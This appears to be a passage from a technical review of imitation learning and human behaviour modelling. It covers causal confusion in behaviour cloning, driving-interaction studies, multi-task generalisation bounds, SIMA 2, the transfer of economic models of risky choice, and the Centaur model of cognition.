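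The previous action is often the cue that a model is most likely to rely on too much. Suppose a driver is either braking or not, and repeats the previous action on 95% of timesteps. A model that ignores the road and gives "same as before" a probability of 0.95 has a cross-entropy of 0.199, much better than the 0.693 for guessing. But if the model controls a simulated driver, the driver will start braking at random moments, whether or not anyone is crossing the road.

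*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern, in which models that rely on a misleading cue predict the recorded actions well but perform poorly when they act. More recordings from the same source won't correct this if the cue accompanies the action in all of them.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy separates the situation into factors, trains a policy that can take any combination of them as input, and then tries combinations in the environment to find the right one. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors, and the researchers tested the remedy only in fairly simple artificial settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with clones that copy the previous action, which allows a simpler method that needs no trials in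 the environment.

Pfrommer and colleagues instead decide which inputs to hide from the clone by choosing how episodes start, which experimenters can usually do. Their method doesn't require asking the demonstrator any further questions. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input that influences the demonstrator's actions. They tested it on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a robot arm.

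Misleading cues are less of a problem for a model that only has to predict. A brake light is a good sign that a car is slowing down, as long as brake lights work the same way where the model is used and the prediction isn't needed before the light comes on. A collision-warning system does need the prediction earlier, so it can't rely on the light.

### A partner that exploits the model

An AI partner trained with a human model is likely to make the model's errors worse. Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning will exploit distribution shift in a cloned human model. Training favours whatever scores highest with the model, including plans that only work because the model is wrong about people.

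Suppose an AI cook can choose between a familiar plan worth 60 points and ten unfamiliar plans worth 40 points each. Its model of human behaviour predicts people correctly in the familiar plan. In each unfamiliar plan, the model's errors make the plan look either 30 points better or 30 points worse than it is, with equal probability. These errors average zero, but if they are independent, there is a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one unfamiliar plan looks worth 70 points. The AI cook then picks that plan and earns 40 points with a real person, 20 fewer than if it had stayed with what people normally do.

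Testing the human model on recordings of two people won't reveal the problem, since people don't seek out the model's mistakes. A better check is to compare the AI's score when playing with the model to its score when playing with real people, then look at the games where the difference is greatest.

### Merging in front of a simulated driver

The opposite error, in which a model makes a good plan look bad, can be even harder to correct. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, found a case of this when they compared several ways of learning to drive near a person. Other researchers often cite this work as Choudhury et al., after the lead author of the version first posted in 2019. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

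In one simulation, a robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver is approaching from behind in the middle or left lane. The robot car does best if it moves into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it loses time.

A program simulates the human driver by planning five steps ahead. It is designed to make progress, avoid other cars, keep away from the lane edges, stay on the road and drive smoothly. It also has access to the robot car's plan, which is a strong assumption.

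The goal-based model assumes that the driver plans in exactly this way, and learns only how much weight the driver gives each of the five aims. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's next moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot car's plan. Both models started with some training on recordings of the human driving alone. The researchers also tested PPO, which learned to drive without a model of the human.

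| Learner | Further data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-based model | Off-policy: the human near a car driving at constant speed | Did well from the start and improved |
| Black box | The same off-policy data | Did not improve |
| Black box | On-policy: the human near a robot car using the current model | Did not improve |
| Black box | On-policy data plus idealised data from a robot car that already knew how the human would react | Reached the goal-based model's level with about ten times the data |
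| PPO | Its own trial and error | Needed several orders of magnitude more data and never came close |

Even with the idealised data, the black-box model's car on average still let the human pass before merging. PPO was at a disadvantage because, unlike the other methods, it had no model of how the cars move to use for planning ahead.

On-policy data didn't help the black-box model, which is surprising because such data are supposed to fix distribution shift. The model had learned from a human driving alone, so it predicted that the human would ignore the robot car, and the robot car waited. The new data covered only what happens when the robot car waits. The retrained model therefore still had no basis for predicting that people make room, and the robot car waited again.

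The same problem appears in an invented example where merging in front of a human driver is worth 10 points if the human makes room and −100 if not, while waiting is worth 4. If the model puts the chance of the human making room at 10%, it values merging at −89, so the robot car waits. If the real chance is 98%, merging is worth 7.8, but the car never tries it and so never collects the data that would correct the model. DAgger can have this problem too when it is used to model a person, because it only collects data in situations the current system reaches.

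The goal-based model avoided this failure because it already included the assumption that drivers avoid collisions. It could therefore predict that a driver would slow down for a car merging in front, although its training data contained no example of this. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly luck in how training began. If the model had started with no weight on avoiding collisions, and its data had never shown the human reacting to another car, it would have failed too.

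The comparison is also unfair to imitation from real traffic. Drivers often merge in front of each other, so recordings of ordinary driving would contain many of the reactions that the off-policy data lacked. Swamy and colleagues mention mixing in such recordings, or exploring more deliberately, as alternatives to their idealised data.

### Wrong predictions that gave good plans

Swamy and colleagues had favoured the goal-based model by giving it exactly the right assumptions, so they then changed the simulated human in eight ways. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and another panicked and stopped when a car came too close. The most difficult was an aggressive driver who tried to stay in front of the robot car.

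The goal-based model predicted all of these drivers better at first. The black-box model, which had idealised data where possible, later matched it in most cases but never did better. This is odd because a flexible model with enough of the right data should eventually predict an unusual driver better than a model with false assumptions.

Better predictions didn't lead to better driving. With the aggressive driver, the goal-based model wrongly predicted that the human would slow down a lot, which made merging in front look like the best choice over the few steps that the robot car could plan ahead. A correct prediction would have made merging in front look like a bad choice over those steps. But it gave a higher total reward over the whole drive, so the wrong prediction made up for the short planning horizon.

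In a different task, the two errors could just as easily have added up. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to do better in general if they have enough data from the right situations. They had also abandoned an earlier task, in which the robot car came up behind a human and tried to get them to move over. Almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so they couldn't use the task to tell a good human model from a bad one.

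Models trained on the original driver were also tested with altered drivers, to see what happens when people change. The goal-based model generally did better. Three of the altered drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier, and the goal-based model still predicted that merging would work. The black-box model's predictions got worse because the slower drivers produced inputs that weren't in its training data. With two other altered drivers, who behaved much like the original, both models did as well as before.

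All of these "humans" were programs, including those that broke the model's assumptions, and every version except the panicking one was still built to plan for some set of aims. Real drivers may depart from the goal-based model in ways that none of the eight versions did. The simulation is therefore better evidence of how on-policy data can fail than of how often they do.

### Switching to a planner

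Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with recordings of real drivers. They trained two models to predict where a car would go over the next 30 timesteps. One was a neural network, and the other learned a set of driving aims from the same data and planned a route to match. In the main test, all the training data came from cars that left a roundabout by one exit, while the test included every exit. The table shows how far the predicted positions were from the real ones on average:

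| Predictor | Familiar exit | All exits |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.53 m | 2.96 m |
| Planner | 0.72 m | 0.80 m |
| Switch when five networks disagree | 0.55 m | 1.27 m |
| Switch when recent motion looks unfamiliar | 0.52 m | 0.91 m |
| Switch when a classifier rejects the prediction | 0.54 m | 0.68 m |
| Switch after watching the driver for 5 timesteps | 0.49 m | 0.82 m |
| Switch after watching for 30 timesteps | 0.42 m | 0.62 m |

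The neural network did better than the planner on the familiar exit but much worse across all exits. The last five rows are for combinations of the two models, which use the network by default and the planner when something suggests the network is wrong.

Disagreement between networks was a poor warning of errors because the networks often all made the same mistake, possibly because they had learned the same misleading cue from the same data. The classifier, which Sun and colleagues trained on the network's worst predictions, worked better. It seems to have learned obvious signs of trouble, such as a predicted path that leaves the road or runs through a stop sign. With all exits included, it beat both the network and the planner.

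Watching the driver for 30 timesteps gave the lowest error, but by then the period to be predicted is over, so this result is useful only as a target for the other methods.

The network learned from only 1,948 examples in this test, so a lack of data may explain some of its failure. Both models also received the route the car would follow, including its exit, so neither had to infer the driver's destination. A planner without this information would have to do so, and could be confidently wrong.

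### More data or more structure

The driving studies favour built-in assumptions, such as that people avoid collisions, but neither study compared these with a large set of recordings that covered the difficult situations. Park and Levine had unlimited data, but all of it came from the demonstrator's own attempts. To find out which remedy works, researchers would have to vary the amount of data, the kind of data and the built-in assumptions separately.

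In Overcooked, researchers could collect two datasets using the same number of hours of players' time. One would contain additional games between people. The other would contain games between people and the latest AI partner, along with games in which a person takes over after a clone has gone wrong. Researchers would train a plain clone and a more structured model on each dataset, at several sizes, and test them on new people. The structured model might be a clone that starts from self-play, or one that switches to a planner, as Sun and colleagues' did.

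If the plain clone's errors after its own mistakes and with AI partners kept falling as ordinary recordings were added, more data would be enough. If the errors levelled off but fell with the second set, the clone would need different data rather than more structure. If the structured model was still clearly better with plenty of the second kind of data, its assumptions would be supplying something that recordings couldn't supply at a reasonable cost.

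The test should also include a rule change that none of the players had met before, such as soup that burns if nobody collects it in time. A plain clone has no recordings of how people react to the new rule, however many games it was trained on under the old one. A structured model could at least predict that people will hurry back to the pot, and the researchers could then count how many games under the new rule the clone needs before it predicts people's behaviour equally well.

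## Training one model on many environments at once

Researchers who train one model on many environments hope that some regularities in behaviour hold across all of them, such as people hurrying back to whatever they are about to lose. For example, if players in other games run back to an oven before the bread is ruined, a clone trained on recordings of those games might learn something about how people react to burning soup. A model that had learned these regularities would need few or no recordings from a new environment.

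Extra environments can also distinguish between explanations that fit a single environment equally well. In the earlier example of a wall between the cook and the pot, the gap in the first kitchen is always at the top, so "go up" and "go towards the gap" predict the same actions. One kitchen with the gap at the bottom is enough to show which rule people are following, whereas more games in the first kitchen would not help. If each kitchen's gap is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom, the chance that all m training kitchens have it in the same place is 2 × 0.5^m, which is 50% with two kitchens, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten.

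### Pooling, one demonstration and a behavioural prior

The simplest method is to pool the recordings from every environment and minimise the usual cross-entropy over all of them. This gives a single policy π(a | s), so the state description has to include what kind of environment the model is in. Yang and colleagues trained a plain clone this way on one game from each of about 20 kitchens, and it never delivered a soup in a new kitchen, so pooling a little data from several environments isn't enough by itself.

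In *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave the network a demonstration of the task as an extra input. Their data covered many tasks, such as stacking blocks into different towers, with several demonstrations of each. In training, they drew two demonstrations of the same task. The network received the whole of one and a state from the other, and had to predict the action that followed that state:

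π(a | s, demonstration)

The required tower kept changing, so the network could only do well by inferring from the demonstration what to build. After training, someone could show it a new tower once, and it would try to build that tower without any change to its weights. A model of human behaviour could use a person's earlier game in the same way, to infer that person's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer similarly predicted a player's next action from the game so far, although it had learned from simulated players.

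Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Parrot*, used data from many tasks to speed up later reinforcement learning. They trained a network f to turn random numbers z into an action that suits the current state:

a = f(z, s)

Random values of z then produce the kinds of action that worked in earlier tasks, so a robot facing a new task starts by reaching for objects instead of moving its arm at random. The robot uses reinforcement learning to choose z instead of choosing the action directly. Because the network is invertible, every action still corresponds to some z, so the robot can learn to do things that the earlier data didn't contain. Like Yang and colleagues' self-play network, this is a behavioural prior, but it comes from data on other tasks. It was designed to help find a rewarding policy quickly, and that policy need not resemble what a person would do.

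### More environments or more recordings of each

Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, prove a bound that separates the number of tasks from the number of demonstrations of each. Suppose people demonstrate m tasks, n times each, and a clone then attempts new tasks from the same source. Leaving out constant factors, the average reward it loses, compared with the best policy for each task, is at most:

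R × H × [e₁ + e₂ + √(I × |A| × log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π| × m/δ) / n]

R is the maximum total reward, H is the number of steps and |A| is the number of available actions. |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned and δ limits the chance that the bound fails, as in Foster and colleagues' guarantee. e₁ consists of the demonstrator's departures from the best actions, and e₂ consists of the clone's errors on its own training data. I measures how much the demonstrator's decisions depend on knowing which task this is.

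Quadrupling m halves the square-root term, and quadrupling n divides the last term by four. Suppose that with 50 tasks and 20 demonstrations of each, the square-root term is 0.20 and the last term is 0.04. Ignoring the slow growth of log m, the bound changes like this:

| Training data | Error from unseen tasks | Error from few demonstrations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 20 demonstrations each | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
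| 50 tasks, 80 demonstrations each | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 200 tasks, 20 demonstrations each | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 800 tasks, 20 demonstrations each | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The second and third rows both use 4,000 demonstrations, but spreading them over more tasks helps much more than having more for each task. With only 50 tasks, no number of demonstrations could bring the sum below 0.20.

In the same formula, the last term is large when the demonstrations are spread too thinly across tasks. It would be 0.80 for a thousand tasks with one demonstration each. That is probably too pessimistic, because this part of the proof doesn't account for what the clone learns about one task from another. The proof also assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing after the same history, which people don't.

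Reducing I has the same effect as adding tasks. Suppose there are 256 equally likely mazes and the demonstrator sees enough to identify which one it is in, so I is 8 bits. If the demonstrator instead sees only enough to tell which of four equal-sized groups the maze belongs to, I falls to 2 bits, a quarter of its previous value, and the square-root term halves.

Zisselman and colleagues therefore hid part of the screen from their demonstrators. Twenty volunteers played 200 levels of each of two maze games, once with the whole map in view and once seeing only the area around their character. The clones always received the full picture. This table shows how clones trained on 100 levels of the simpler game did in new mazes, where reaching the goal is worth 10 points. The last row is from earlier research by others, in which the demonstrator was a program:

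| Demonstrator | Levels | Recordings | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the full map | 100 | 2,000 | 3.35 |
| People with the full map, more recordings | 100 | 4,608 | 3.65 |
| People with a restricted view | 100 | 2,000 | 6.37 |
| Program trained by reinforcement learning | 200 | 15,385 | 4.46 |

More than doubling the recordings on the same levels added only 0.30 points, about as much as scores varied between training runs. This fits the claim that extra demonstrations of familiar tasks do little for new ones. The results don't show how much extra levels help, because the only row with more levels also has a different demonstrator and far more recordings.

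The researchers also taught a robot to fit pegs into holes, recording 400 demonstrations for each shape. After training on a square and a star, an ordinary clone succeeded with a new plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and with an ellipse in 17%. A clone trained on demonstrations by people who couldn't see the shape of the hole succeeded in 100% and 96%. The researchers operated the robot themselves, so they knew what result they hoped for. They trained other clones on up to five shapes, but each extra shape added another 400 demonstrations, so these results don't isolate the effect of the number of tasks either.

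Restricting what people can see doesn't help to model their ordinary behaviour, because it changes how they behave. Volunteers who saw the full map took 28.6 steps on average to finish a maze, while those with a restricted view took 51.6. A clone of the second group finds its way through new mazes better than a clone of the first, but it would predict that players search for the goal when ordinary players walk straight to it. Reducing the square-root term in a model of human behaviour therefore requires collecting data from more environments.

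Wang (2025), in *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning*, argues that researchers should collect varied actions as well as varied scenes. In most robot data, the demonstrator does nearly the same thing every time a situation comes up. Wang derives an upper limit on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. The limit is lower when the network's weights depend less on the particular dataset, and Wang argues that this dependence falls when demonstrators act in varied ways in the same situation.

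Recordings of many different people already contain this variety, so the objection is weaker for human models than for robots. But a smaller gap between training and test error doesn't mean a smaller error, because the lowest cross-entropy that any model could reach goes up when people vary more. Wang's argument is also purely theoretical and relies on approximations that may not hold for a real network.

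### One agent for many video games

The mazes all came from one generator, whereas commercial video games differ in graphics, menus and rules. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a single agent on seven such games and three research environments. The agent sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a player would. It starts from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for language and images, and most of its additional training data are recordings of people playing. Some played freely and afterwards described what they had done. Others played in pairs, one giving instructions and the other following them. The team then used reinforcement learning to improve the agent on tasks that a program could check.

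The team kept three games out of training and measured success rates in two of them, *ASKA* (in which players build a Viking village) and Minecraft. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 types attempted, while SIMA 1 did so in only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider.

SIMA 1 had also trained on many games, so variety can't be the main reason for the improvement. SIMA 2 had a much stronger starting model, reinforcement learning and one more game. Its starting model had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet, so that game was not entirely new to it. The team chose *ASKA* partly because it came out only in 2024. But general knowledge was not enough without training on how to act, since even in the ten training environments, the version of Gemini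 that SIMA 2 started from succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks, and a larger version on 7.0%.

For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never tried *ASKA* or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they completed about 32% of a sample of tasks in *ASKA* and 19% in Minecraft. The team counted only first attempts because people learned the basics within two or three tasks. The team concludes that the agent's initial success in a new game is approaching a beginner's.

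The agent succeeded about as often as beginners did, but that doesn't make it a model of a beginner. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly, and the team warns against reading too much into the comparison. The training also favoured success over behaving like a person. The team filtered out low-quality play, and reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, whether or not a person would have finished them that way. In the familiar games, people lost time to inattention and clumsy mouse control, which a model of human behaviour should reproduce.

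Researchers could measure how closely the agent resembles first-time players by giving it the screens those players saw and checking how much probability it assigned to their next key presses. A good model of these players would also have to predict their rapid learning, since someone may play their third task in a new game quite differently from their first.

### Drivers in another dataset

Driving research comes closer to measuring likeness to human behaviour, because it scores a predictor by how near its paths are to those real road users took. In *UniTraj* (2024), Feng, Bahari and colleagues converted several driving datasets to a common format. They found that predictors trained on one dataset did much worse on another. Training on the datasets together improved accuracy a lot and gave the best result at the time on the nuScenes dataset.

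The pooled training data included drives from nuScenes, though, so the result shows only that recordings from elsewhere can add to local ones. To test whether they can replace local recordings, researchers would have to train on every dataset but one and test on the one left out. Even then, a poor score might have little to do with how people drive there, because datasets also differ in how they record cars and how much detail their maps contain.

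### Risky choices in 44 groups of people

Choices between gambles avoid most of these complications, because the same few numbers describe any simple lottery. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses data from 14 earlier papers on 44 groups of people, who gave between 72 and 8,906 answers per group. Each answer is the guaranteed payment that a person considered as good as a given lottery with two possible prizes.

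The researchers compared two economic theories with two flexible methods. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number, which sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. Their version of prospect theory has four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression predicts the answer to a lottery mainly from the answers to similar lotteries.

They first trained and tested each method on different answers from the same group. The flexible methods had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Then they fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another, for every possible pair. They divided the error in the new group by the lowest error that any of the methods could reach when fitted to that group directly, so a score of 1 means that nothing was lost:

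| Method | Error within a group, relative to the random forest | Error in a new group, relative to the lowest reached |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1.00 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The ranges in the last column run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. If all groups come from the same source, training on one of these groups and testing on a new one gives a result inside the corresponding range with a probability of at least 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or about 81%. The theory that predicted worst within a group had the range with the lowest upper limit for new groups.

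The flexible methods were less reliable, but not always worse. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much. In most of the others it did about as well or somewhat worse, but in the worst case its error was more than 30 times that of prospect theory.

One possible explanation is that flexible methods learn the quirks of a particular group of people. Andrews and colleagues tested this with 30 groups from different countries who had faced nearly identical lotteries. On this data, the economic theories no longer had lower raw error than the flexible methods. Moving to new people hurt every method about equally, so most of the difference in the full data must have come from moving to new lotteries.

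The paper illustrates this with a small example. Suppose the only training data are that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree learns to answer $3. Expected utility theory can treat x dollars as worth x^k, where k has to satisfy:

0.5 × 10^k = 3^k

This gives k = 0.576. The next lottery offers a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, and people value it at $11. Under the theory, its value is 0.1 × 20^k + 0.9 × 10^k = 3.95, the same as the value of receiving $10.87 for sure. The tree still predicts $3, although the lottery pays at least $10.

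The researchers could also predict where the random forest would do badly without looking at anyone's answers. The best single predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training data. After training on one of the three groups where it never varied, the random forest's error was predicted to be 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times for the other groups.

Training on three groups instead of one made the random forest's results much less variable, though the upper limits for the economic theories were still lower. This gives some support for training on many environments, because the random forest, a flexible method, gained more from the extra groups than the theories did.

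However, random forests and kernel regression are unusually bad at extrapolation. A random forest can only predict averages of answers in its training data, so if none of those answers is above $10, it can never predict $15. When kernel regression, in the form used here, is given lotteries unlike any in its training data, its predictions move towards zero. A large neural network could fail in other ways or do better, so these results are stronger evidence for the general argument for structure than for a particular estimate of how badly imitation transfers.

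### Can a training set be wide enough?

Supporters of imitation can argue that all these failures come from narrow data, and that a broad enough training set would bring every new environment within the range the model has already seen. Centaur, a language model trained on data from many psychology experiments, applies this idea to laboratory behaviour.

The reply is more plausible if each feature of an environment affects behaviour separately, because the model then has to see every setting of each feature but not every combination of settings. Suppose kitchens differ in ten features with three settings each, such as whether the pot is near, far or in between. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, and 100 recorded kitchens would cover less than 0.2% of them. But 20 random kitchens would have a 99% chance of including all 30 settings.

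The difficulty grows when features interact. For instance, a distant pot may matter much more if the corridor is narrow. On average, 20 random kitchens would miss about 38 of the 405 possible pairs of settings. A hundred kitchens would almost certainly include every pair, though not every combination of three.

Adding more of these kitchens would never introduce an eleventh feature, such as burning soup. A model could only learn about burning soup from a different kind of environment, which someone would have to think of including. Similarly, in the gambling data, another thousand answers about lotteries with the same prizes wouldn't have taught the random forest what a larger prize is worth.

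Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play in millions of computer-generated kitchens, but collecting human data means paying people to play in each one. The environments researchers can afford to record are also rarely a random sample of those where the model will be used. A carmaker may have recordings from ten sunny cities and want to sell cars in a snowy one. The bound on the number of tasks doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that old and new tasks are drawn from the same distribution.

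The reply can also become impossible to refute, because a model's defenders can blame any failure in a new environment on too narrow a training set. To make a testable prediction, they would have to say in advance how many environments the model needs, how these should vary, and which new ones it should then handle.

### A test on whole environments

Such a test could use Overcooked, with 320 randomly generated kitchens. Researchers would record 16 games in each of 20 kitchens, four in each of another 60 and one in each of the remaining 240, for a total of 800 games. They could then train three clones on 320 recordings each, using one game from each of the 320 kitchens, four from each of 80 or 16 from each of 20. Paying each of the two players $11 a game would cost $17,600.

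They would test the clones on new people in three sets of five kitchens:

- new layouts from the same generator
- layouts with something the generator never produces, such as a door that only opens from one side
- familiar layouts with a new rule, such as burning soup

Each test kitchen would need 32 recorded games. Local clones would train on 1, 4 or 16 of them, and another 16 would be kept for testing. These 480 games would add $10,560 to the cost. The researchers should also test a goal-based model that knows the rules of each kitchen.

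Comparison with the local clones would show how many local recordings pooled training can replace. If the clone trained on 320 kitchens predicted people in a new layout as well as a local clone trained on 16 recordings, nobody would need to record that kitchen, and the complaint about transfer would not hold for changes of layout. The burning soup is a harder test. If the clones made the same errors there however many kitchens they had trained on, while the goal-based model predicted that people would run back to the pot, training on more kitchens of the same kind would not fix those errors.

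## General models of behaviour trained on many psychology experiments

Recording people in hundreds of new kitchens would be expensive, but psychologists have already run thousands of experiments, and many psychologists publish every choice their participants made. Each experiment is an environment with its own rules. A network built to take payoffs and probabilities as input can't also take a list of words to memorise, but a language model can learn from all the experiments if researchers write each one out as text.

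### An experiment written as a transcript

Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The transcript begins with the instructions and then has a line for each choice, such as "You press <<J>>. You get 6 points.", where the double angle brackets mark the participant's response. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training raises the probability of the marked responses only, so the model learns to predict people's choices rather than the experimenters' wording. This is behaviour cloning with the usual cross-entropy loss, where the state is everything that has happened in the session so far.

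Each transcript covers a participant's whole session. By the 50th choice, the model's input includes the participant's 49 earlier choices and their results, so the model can adapt to that person's habits without any change to its weights.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this method to build a model called Centaur. They transcribed 160 experiments by hand into a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. The experiments include gambling tasks, memory tests, category learning and planning.

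Centaur starts from Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. The researchers left its weights fixed and added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + α × XL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y is its output and W holds the original weights. L₁ and L₂ are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, and α sets the size of the correction. Binz and colleagues used matrices of width 8. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs, L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000 numbers at that width, compared with about 67 million in W. Across the whole model, the number of new weights was 0.15% of the number of original weights. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

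Writing experiments as text still involves some design by hand, and Binz and colleagues simplified the experiments where they thought it appropriate. They acknowledge that the format excludes experiments that language can't express. Fast games are also hard to fit into the transcripts, which had a limit of roughly 32,768 tokens. A three-minute game of Overcooked has about 1,200 timesteps, which leaves about 27 tokens per timestep to describe both cooks, the pots and everything on the counters.

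### New people, new stories and new rules

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the remaining 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, each designed for particular kinds of task and fitted to data from the same training participants.

They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the "two-step task", in which a first choice affects which options come next. The versions in Psych-101 tell participants that they are flying spaceships to other planets, and the new one has magic carpets instead. Another experiment, called Maggie's farm, adds a third option to a gambling task that has two in Psych-101. A third used logical reasoning questions based on the Law School Admission Test, or LSAT, because the researchers had deliberately kept logical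 reasoning out of the training data. The table shows the cross-entropy in each test:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A cross-entropy of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Llama did almost as well as the cognitive models, although those models had been fitted to data from other people in the same experiments and Llama had only the transcript up to that point.

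Centaur's uncertainty was also related to how long people took to respond. A statistical model using it explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's uncertainty and 77% using that of the cognitive models.

Centaur beat Llama on the logical reasoning experiment, but it may have done no better than guessing. LSAT questions normally have five possible answers, and guessing uniformly among five would score 1.61. This comparison holds only if the experiment kept that format and recorded nothing else.

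Binz and colleagues report that Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment, but the full results in the preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), contain two exceptions. In a test of grammar judgement, a table of how often people gave each answer did slightly better. In the two-option gambling task that Maggie's farm extends, a simple learning model scored 0.36 to Centaur's 0.40 (lower is better). With a third option added, the same learning model scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing. This is the reverse of what Andrews and colleagues found for choices between gambles, where simple theories transferred more reliably than flexible methods. But the result comes from only one cognitive model, with parameters taken from one other task.

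Centaur could also adapt to each person, while the cognitive models used a single set of parameters for everyone. Binz and colleagues tested how much this mattered in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later payments. When they gave Centaur each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models, so its lead in these experiments came from the rest of the transcript. A fairer comparison would let the cognitive models adjust their parameters to each person as the session went on.

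### A good predictor or a model of the mind

Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. In the preprint, they compare it with 12 criteria that the psychologist Allen Newell set for a unified theory of the mind, and judge that it meets nine. Centaur inherited some of those nine from Llama, such as using language and having a vast amount of knowledge.

Critics doubt that good predictions justify this description. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes the idea that reproducing people's behaviour indicates some similarity in the underlying mechanisms to Binz and colleagues. It argues that evaluating a fine-tuned language model in experiments requires careful examination of the training data. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), on the limits of prediction as explanation, still credits the project with valuable contributions, including a large dataset of many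 experiments in a common format.

Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet's *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* cites Bowers and colleagues (2025) for the related objection that a high average score can't show whether a model uses the information the participant used or simply whichever pattern in the text predicts best. For example, a model might predict someone's next key press from their last five without using anything about the game.

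Binz and colleagues offer brain recordings as evidence of a deeper similarity between Centaur and people. Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. But the predictions were best for the left motor cortex, and the preprint suggests that this may be because participants pressed buttons with their right hands and Centaur is good at predicting their choices. For people reading unrelated sentences, the improvement over Llama was tiny and only just significant (p = .045).

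Oh and Gobet agree that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition, since they don't specify a mechanism. They propose using such models to estimate the noise ceiling and find gaps in existing theories. Binz and colleagues found such a gap using an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert's opinion to break ties. Centaur predicted choices better than this rule when people chose a product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it.

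The researchers therefore replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. This improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), about the same as Centaur's 72.5. They revised and scored the rule on the same participants, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. Using Centaur this way requires its predictions to come from the task rather than from a shortcut, but doesn't require it to resemble the mind.

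### Does it use the instructions?

According to Oh and Gobet, two teams of critics found evidence of such a shortcut. Centaur kept most of its accuracy when Xie and Zhu (2025) reduced the transcripts to the participant's past choices, and when Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions. Liu and Ding also tested Centaur with misleading instructions. Each team examined only four experiments.

Oh and Gobet ran a larger test with eight models of their own, which they had fine-tuned on Psych-101. They removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

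R = (log k − cross-entropy after removal) / (log k − original cross-entropy)

Here k is the number of possible responses, so log k is the score from guessing uniformly. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. The last column shows what their average results would mean for an invented experiment with two options and an original cross-entropy of 0.45:

| What the model received | R | Cross-entropy in the example |
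|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| No task instructions | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Only a list of possible responses for instructions, with the details of what people saw and won replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 | 0.72 |
| Past choices and the list of possible responses | −0.26 | 0.76 |

These results contradict the claim that past choices are enough. Xie and Zhu's finding held for two tasks that both studies examined, but not on average. However, unfamiliar wording may have caused some of the drop. The models had never trained on text full of phrases like "some points", and they did worse than guessing, which suggests that these phrases pushed them towards wrong predictions. To find out how much past choices alone can predict, researchers would have to fine-tune a model on transcripts that contain only those choices.

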